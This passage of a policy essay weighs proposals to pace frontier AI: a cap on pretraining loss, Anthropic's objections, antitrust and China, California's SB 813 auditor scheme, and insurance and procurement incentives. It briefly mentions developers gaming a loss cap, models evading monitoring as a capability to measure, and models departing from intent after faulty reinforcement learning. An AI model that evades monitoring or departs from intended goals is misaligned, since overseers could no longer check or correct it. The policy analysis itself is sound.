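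The measure has an advantage over counting chips or operations because it also captures progress from better methods. That progress has recently been fast. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed OpenAI's published figures and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. OpenAI tested the models on a small sample of its own code, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the sudden change is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts that but thinks it possible.

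### Anthropic's objections

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomes the idea of shared measures and publishes Anthropic's loss curve, but objects to using loss as a limit.

His main complaint is that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which a model is rewarded for doing tasks well. He compares OpenAI's published losses with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many tests. The figures below come from *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026).

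| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also differ in capability despite nearly identical losses, scoring 130, 133 and 140.

Kaplan also fears that a limit on pretraining would make companies put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce a model that departs from what people intend. Anthropic uses thousands of practice environments for this stage and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, also cites the point in Anthropic's reply that developers could use the wait to find better ways to train.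 Their next model might then improve more suddenly once the limit moved.

These objections show that some progress would continue under the limit, but the limit could still slow it a good deal. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates that capability scores for open-weight reasoning models rise 52 per cent as fast at a fixed perplexity as they do at the open-weight frontier, with a range of 35 to 75 per cent. If closed models behaved the same way, a year's progress would take nearly two years under the limit. Ivanov is unsure that they would, and companies forbidden to improve pretraining would certainly work harder on other ways to improve their models.

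### Why a measure that is easy to game fails

The strongest objection to using loss as a shared standard is that a developer can raise a model's measured loss with almost no effort and without making the model worse. Companies usually try to inflate their scores, which takes some work, but a cap rewards bad scores instead.

Even honest developers can get different numbers for the same skill because they split text into tokens differently. If a model's total loss on a passage is 900, splitting the passage into 1,000 tokens gives an average loss of 0.90 per token. Splitting it into 1,300 shorter tokens gives 0.69, which is inside the range that worries Pachocki. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a simple limit on loss per token would make Anthropic's models look closer to the limit than they are. A developer near the limit could also move away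 from it by switching to longer tokens.

Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would close that gap, but a dishonest developer could still flatten the probabilities it reports. If it lowers the probability of a correct token from 0.9 to 0.8, the loss on that token doubles from 0.11 to 0.22, but the model still ranks the token first and is just as useful. An auditor with access to the model could undo this. A developer could also keep some kinds of text out of pretraining and teach them in a later stage that the measure ignores. An auditor would need to inspect the training data and the later stages to detect this.

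Another difficulty is that the developers use different test text. OpenAI's figures come from its own private code, which it can hardly give to a rival that might train on it, and Anthropic's come from other data, so only the shapes of the two curves are comparable. A common limit would need a common text that no developer had seen, held by a trustworthy organization. Hassabis's proposed standards body could hold the text, and the double-blind method that OpenMined tested with Google would let it measure a model without revealing the text or receiving the weights.

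The two-developer model shows what happens if nobody solves these problems. If the firms face the prisoner's dilemma every year and an auditor has a probability *q* of catching a cheat each year, a firm does better to keep its word only if it values money next year at least 2/(2 + *q*) as much as the same amount today. That threshold is 67 per cent if detection is certain and 95 per cent if the auditor catches a false score only one year in ten. A firm in a close race may well not be that patient, and an honest firm that doubts its rival's patience also has reason to leave the agreement first.

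Kaplan proposes three other measures: the ability of the fully trained model, its skill at evading monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He wants auditors inside the companies to verify them. A developer would find it harder to understate the ability of a model on sale, because customers would notice if it were better than its official score. But outsiders can't see a model that the company uses only internally, so a developer could still understate that model's ability. Kaplan's measures are better than loss alone mainly because they cover more of what matters, but they depend just as heavily on the auditors.

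The exchange was useful because one company disclosed information that could help its competitors and a close rival quickly did the same, as in the stag hunt. Pachocki acknowledged that his figures would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position. Mowshowitz called on Anthropic and Google to publish theirs, and twelve days after Pachocki's statement, Kaplan said he was "responding in kind". However, a company sacrifices much less by sharing a past loss curve than by giving up a lead.

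### Competition law, China and the share sales

American competition law forbids agreements between rivals that unreasonably restrain trade. A common safety test is fairly easy to defend, because the companies still compete to build the best model that passes it. An agreement not to build a better model looks more like a cartel restricting output. Each company could adopt the limit separately, as Pachocki's proposal allows, but a court might still treat coordinated promises as an agreement.

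Amodei wants the government to give frontier developers waivers from these rules. Altman welcomes federal standards but says OpenAI need not wait for an exemption before it acts on safety. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objects that a few powerful companies in one country would write everyone's rules "behind an antitrust waiver". Gomez competes with those companies, but he is right that they could set limits that suit themselves. Public supervision would help with both that problem and antitrust liability. In 1975 the Supreme Court protected stock exchanges' fixed commissions from an antitrust challenge because Congress had given the SEC power to supervise them. An AI body with a government supervisor might get similar protection if Congress provided for it, and the supervisor could reject rules that shut out smaller firms.

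Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has argued that the United States would lose its leadership with even a month's delay. The effect depends on whether the delay applies to releases or to research. Under a 30-day review, every American model would reach customers 30 days later, but developers would continue their research in the meantime. If the United States were six months ahead, its lead in released products would fall to five months and stay there. Under a limit on progress, the loss would grow over time. If a cap cut American progress to 52 per cent of its speed and Chinese developers ignored it, the six-month lead would disappear in about a year.

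Zuckerberg's argument is therefore weak against Hassabis's tests and much stronger against OpenAI's limits. Amodei answers that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up little strategic advantage. He compares it to Cold War treaties that capped missiles but left each side its deterrent. He admits that agreement with China would be difficult. He considers a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, the most feasible step. Shared testing would be harder to agree on, and a limit on how fast AI improves itself would be harder still.

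Hassabis's plan would give the standards body some power over Chinese developers, who would have to pass the tests to sell frontier models in the United States. The requirement would not apply to companies that sell only elsewhere, and it would be hard to enforce for models whose weights anyone can download. Within a week of the plan's publication, *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reported that support for the body was growing and that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, had shocked the industry. Strong foreign models make a common standard more useful, but they also make American companies less willing to wait for one.

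President Trump has resisted slowing AI development and wrote in September that "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" But his administration reviewed a plan for a standards body. In November, Altman referred to White House Accords under which the companies had agreed to establish safety standards and best practices, though that agreement alone would not give anyone the power to enforce them.

Investors add to the pressure. Mills reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations in the trillions of dollars, which they would have to justify with steadily better models. She also cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies will spend more than $7 trillion expanding AI over five years. A company about to sell shares has an unusually strong reason to care about its position this year, so it may be too impatient to keep an agreement that is hard to check. OpenAI has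 put off its sale until after 2026 while it continues its safety work. Once a company is listed, though, its investors can sue if it misleads them, so falsely claiming to keep to a limit would carry a legal risk that a voluntary body could not impose by itself.

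## Free tools, public money and legal protection for adopters

Common rules and limits bind every developer. A government or charity can instead leave the choice to each company and make adoption cheaper or more rewarding. This approach has brought website encryption to nearly complete adoption.

### How the web became encrypted

Encryption hides what passes between a visitor and a website. To offer it, a site needs a certificate, a signed file that lets a browser confirm it has reached the right address. Until 2015 most certificates cost money, and a web developer typically needed one to three hours to set up the first one. Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit backed by Mozilla and others, opened to the public in December 2015. It offered free certificates and software that could request, install and renew them automatically.

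According to Firefox's usage data, less than 40 per cent of page loads were encrypted at that point, compared with 58 per cent in June 2017 and 81 per cent in February 2020. By then Let's Encrypt served about 192 million websites with 13 staff and a yearly budget of about $3.35 million, or less than two cents per site.

Along with free certificates, a change to Google's search ranking encouraged sites to adopt encryption, though its effect was probably small. In August 2014 Google began to rank encrypted sites slightly higher in its results. It said the change affected fewer than 1 per cent of searches, and sixteen months later most page loads were still unencrypted.

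The effect of browser warnings is harder to separate from that of the lower cost. Chrome started marking unencrypted pages that asked for passwords or card numbers as "Not secure" in January 2017, and extended the label to all unencrypted pages in July 2018. Encryption rose by about 0.9 percentage points a month in the 19 months after Let's Encrypt opened, mostly before any warnings appeared, and by 0.7 points a month after that. Adoption therefore didn't speed up once the warnings began, but the remaining sites were the slowest to change and might have taken much longer without the warnings.

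The two measures also affected different sites. Most page loads go to large sites, which could always afford a certificate, so the price explains little of their delay in adopting encryption. Small sites are far more numerous, and many of their owners would never have set up encryption by hand. Hosting companies could now do it for all their customers at once.

Confidential computing has a similar problem, because small hosting companies may lack the engineers to tune their software for it. If the free serving programs included the necessary fixes, a small company would get them without employing anyone who understood them.

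The comparison fails for most other costs. Google reported in 2010 that encrypting Gmail took less than 1 per cent of its servers' processor time. Encryption revealed no trade secrets and left the page looking the same, so a site that adopted it alone had little reason to fear losing visitors. In the two-developer model, a lone adopter loses 1 even when the technology is free, because some customers leave.

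Checking websites was also much easier than checking AI models. A certificate authority such as Let's Encrypt only has to confirm that the applicant controls a web address, which a computer can do in seconds. It doesn't check whether the applicant is honest. An auditor who judges whether a model is safe needs weeks and a good deal of discretion. A handful of browser makers could also put a warning on nearly every unencrypted site, and nobody has that kind of power over AI models.

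### California's offer of legal protection

California's Senate Bill 813, which State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, proposed to help protect developers from lawsuits if they volunteered to have a private body certify their models. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) describes this as a higher standard of care in exchange for protection from some liability. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes such laws and hoped to become a certifier itself, sponsored the bill.

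Under the first version of California's SB 813, the state's Attorney General would have approved certifiers for three years at a time, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). If a certified model injured someone or damaged property, the certification would have given both its developer and companies that used it a complete defence, unless the misconduct was intentional.

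At a hearing in April 2025, McNerney agreed to replace the defence with a rebuttable presumption. A court would assume that the developer had taken due care, but an injured person could introduce evidence that it had not. The bill stalled that year anyway. By January 2026, the official summary of a new version no longer listed any legal protection, and the trade group TechNet complained that the scheme "lacks clear incentives", according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026).

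A June 2026 version of the bill would have created a seven-member commission to write two sets of standards, one for compliance with the law and one for systems that went well beyond it. The legislature dropped the commission too. Governor Newsom signed the remaining bill on 9 September 2026.

The final text, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, gives the job to an existing state agency. By January 2028 the agency must publish criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing the risks of AI. Developers don't have to hire one. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place under the scheme's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

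| Proposal | What verification does for a developer in court |
|---|---|
| SB 813, March 2025 | Complete defence, except for intentional misconduct |
| SB 813, May 2025 | Presumption of reasonable care, which evidence can rebut |
| SB 813, as signed in September 2026 | The audit is relevant evidence |
| Connecticut's pilot, 2026 | "Evidentiary support" |
| Ohio's HB 628, as introduced | Presumption against liability, which evidence can rebut |

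A companion law, AB 1405, sets up a register of AI auditors by January 2029. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) explains that from then on, only registered auditors may audit the controls a company needs to comply with state law. OpenAI supported both bills. The Business Software Alliance opposed them because it feared California would adopt its own standards while national and international ones were still developing.

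The register addresses an objection that had helped to defeat earlier bills. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) lists several bills, including SB 53, that lost their audit requirements in the legislature. Business groups had argued that the AI auditing profession was "virtually non-existent" and had neither agreed procedures nor rules of conduct. California now has a plan for approving auditors, but as of July it had no law requiring an AI audit. Illinois requires audits but does not license auditors. SB 813 directs the agency to accept audits done for similar purposes where practicable, so one audit might eventually count in both states.

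### Whether the shield would have made models safer

The protection could have been worth a lot. If a developer has a 2 per cent chance each year of causing harm for which a court would order it to pay $500 million, its expected liability is $10 million a year. A complete defence would save all of that, and a presumption that defeated half of such claims would save $5 million, which could pay for an audit at that price. The developer would get this benefit whatever its rival did. The clause that became law is worth much less, because a California court could already consider whether a company had followed good safety practice.

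The main objection was that the savings would come at victims' expense. The Judiciary Committee's analysis gives the example of a company that runs self-driving cars on certified software, notices serious safety problems and sends the cars out anyway. Under the first version, the family of a pedestrian killed by one of the cars could not have recovered damages from the company or the developer.

Legal protection also weakens the incentive to prevent harm. Suppose the same developer could halve its 2 per cent risk by spending $3 million a year. Without protection, this precaution would cut its expected damages by $5 million, which is more than it costs. With a complete defence it would save the developer nothing, and under the milder presumption it would save only $2.5 million. In either case, a company that cared only about money would skip it. The certifier would have to require this precaution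 and every other one that the threat of a lawsuit used to encourage.

Critics doubted that certifiers would be strict enough. Developers would choose and pay them, so a certifier could win business by demanding less of developers. The worst penalty it faced was losing its designation. In the first version, certifiers would have audited their own independence and reported the result to the Attorney General.

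Supporters replied that government agencies cannot keep up with the technology, and that outside experts could revise standards quickly. Fathom pointed to private bodies that already set standards for company accounts and green buildings. The Attorney General could have removed a certifier if a model it had approved caused significant harm. Another argument for certifiers is that lawsuits deter a company only up to the amount it can pay. A developer worth $1 billion has no more to lose from a $50 billion disaster than from a $1 billion one, but a certifier can require precautions against both.

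That argument supports certification but doesn't require a legal shield. The Consumer Attorneys of California, who represent injured people, said a company could already show a court that it had met a good standard, and that a bad standard shouldn't deprive anyone of a claim. The signed law comes close to their position. I think this was the better outcome while nobody knows how strict the certifiers will be, though it leaves developers with little financial reason to volunteer for certification.

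Like the Illinois law, SB 813 bars fees that depend on the findings but lets developers choose who assesses them. Anthropic's June 2026 policy framework, which the Assembly committee quotes, suggests that governments pay evaluators or arrange pooled funding for them. If whoever ran the pool also chose the evaluator, a developer could no longer pick a lenient one.

### Similar schemes in other states

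Connecticut's legislature approved a pilot version that keeps some legal benefit. The state's consumer protection department may license up to five verifiers. Developers that pass verification get a seal of approval and "evidentiary support" if somebody sues them, according to Fathom. The University of Connecticut will evaluate the pilot and recommend whether to make it permanent. The governor signed the main AI bill, SB 5, in May 2026, and a second bill replaced SB 5's pilot clause with a very similar one.

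Virginia ordered a study of such schemes, due on 1 November 2026. Bills in Ohio and Minnesota would license verifiers, and according to the Ohio Legislature's summary, HB 628 includes a presumption against liability like the one California abandoned. A draft bill in Congress from June 2026 would require large frontier developers to hire a federally licensed verifier twice a year, instead of rewarding those that volunteer for checks.

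Connecticut's evaluation could provide the first real evidence on whether a legal benefit attracts developers. Because there will be at most five verifiers, it may reveal little about whether competition makes them lenient.

### Public money for research

Some verification technology has to be developed before tax breaks or legal protection can encourage companies to adopt it. In *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, Ammann and Dalrymple propose a publicly backed programme of about $30 million over three years to develop one such technology. Each AI chip would share a tamper-proof enclosure with a small extra processor. This processor could prove, for example, how much computing a training run had used or that a model had passed a test, without revealing anything else. The programme is meant to produce a mature prototype and open specifications that chipmakers could build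 from.

They argue that companies won't develop this on their own because none has the right mix of skills, money and incentives. The lack of incentives is the strongest reason for public funding. A frontier developer will pay an engineer to make its confidential servers faster, because if it spends $10 billion a year serving its models, reducing the slowdown from 2 per cent to 1 saves it about $100 million a year. But a tamper-proof enclosure mostly benefits customers, governments and rivals, who can then trust the developer's claims. In the two-developer model, this benefit is *s*, and half of it goes to the other firm.

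The $30 million would not pay for production. Other engineers think rival governments will never trust each other's chips, however good the design, but the hardware could be useful to a company and its customers long before it was good enough for a treaty.

Governments have already paid for related work on a small scale. In 2022 and 2023 Britain and the United States ran joint competitions for privacy technologies, with $1.6 million in prizes. Some teams built systems that let banks look for signs of financial crime, or health bodies forecast infections, without pooling their records. Other teams tried to break those systems. The competitions produced working prototypes, tested on artificial data, that were still far from ready for daily use in a bank.

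### Governments as customers

A government can also refuse to buy from suppliers that cannot support their claims. This increases the revenue a technology brings in without reducing its cost. If a developer spends $5 million a year proving its claims and keeps 25 cents of each extra dollar of sales as profit, it needs $20 million a year in extra government contracts to break even.

The largest working example is FedRAMP, an American programme that began in 2011 and covers cloud services rather than AI models. Cloud companies that want to handle federal data generally have to let an independent assessor test their security. The Government Accountability Office found that 24 large agencies increased their use of FedRAMP approvals by about 60 per cent between July 2019 and April 2023. Estimates of the cost of approval ranged from tens of thousands of dollars to millions. Companies paid because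 they wanted the contracts. Once a service is approved, other agencies can reuse the approval.

The newer state rules for AI require less. California now requires AI vendors seeking state contracts to address risks such as bias and harmful content, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-15* (2026), also known as SB 5, requires state agencies to assess the impact of AI they buy and publish the assessment at least 60 days before using the AI. An agency could meet that requirement by relying on the supplier's own assurances. It would create demand for verification only if it required evidence it could check, such as attestation that its documents go only to approved software.

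Government purchasing rules work well for confidential computing because a supplier can run protected servers for the government and ordinary ones for other customers. They are less effective for measures that change the whole company. For example, a developer is unlikely to slow its research to keep one contract unless the customer is very large.

### Insurance priced on audits

Insurers could reward verification without any new law by charging developers less to insure audited models. Fire insurers did something similar when they helped pay for Underwriters Laboratories as it began testing electrical equipment in the 1890s, because they bore the losses from electrical fires. A tester paid by insurers has less reason to be lenient than one paid by the manufacturer.

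Armilla, a Canadian start-up, began offering a modern version in 2025 with insurers at Lloyd's of London. Armilla first assesses a company's AI system, and the policy can pay out if the system's performance later falls far below the assessed level and causes a loss. The product is too new to show whether cheaper insurance changes how developers behave.

An insurance discount for passing an audit would have to be large to matter to a frontier developer. A developer that bought $300 million of cover at a premium of 3 per cent would pay $9 million a year. OpenAI had reportedly arranged about that much cover for AI risks by late 2025. A 20 per cent discount would save the developer $1.8 million a year, about a third of the price of a $5 million audit.

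Cover on that scale is also small compared with the possible losses. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a single copyright case. Insurers are cautious partly because they have few past claims to learn from, and partly because AI failures, unlike most house fires, can happen together. A fault in one widely used model could injure thousands of customers on the same day.

Insurance and legal protection also work against each other. A company buys liability cover because it might lose a lawsuit. If certification made losing nearly impossible, the company would need little cover, and insurers would have no reason to check its safety.

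### Which costs each instrument can offset

| Instrument | Costs it can offset | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Free automated tools | Engineering and some running cost | Customers may still dislike the technology |
| Public research money | Cost of inventing tools and making them faster | Nobody has to use the results |
| Purchasing rules | Any cost, if the contracts are large enough | They cover only what the government buys |
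| Legal protection | Audit fees and expected damages | Victims may bear the loss |
| Insurance discounts | Part of the audit fees | Cover is small and insurers have little data |

None of these instruments restores the quality a model loses when it is trained with differential privacy. Public money could pay for research into reducing that loss. Until that research succeeds, a subsidy could compensate a company for lost sales, but its customers would still prefer a rival's model.

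These measures also do little to reduce the harm that disclosure can do to a developer. Discounts and contracts don't stop a bad result from frightening customers, and SB 813 doesn't stop litigants from using an auditor's warnings in court.

The cost of delay is too large for most of these schemes to cover. If a model that earns $10 billion a year is delayed by one month, the lost sales are over 25 times the budget of Ammann and Dalrymple's proposed programme. If a rival uses that month to take the lead, the loss continues after the model is released.
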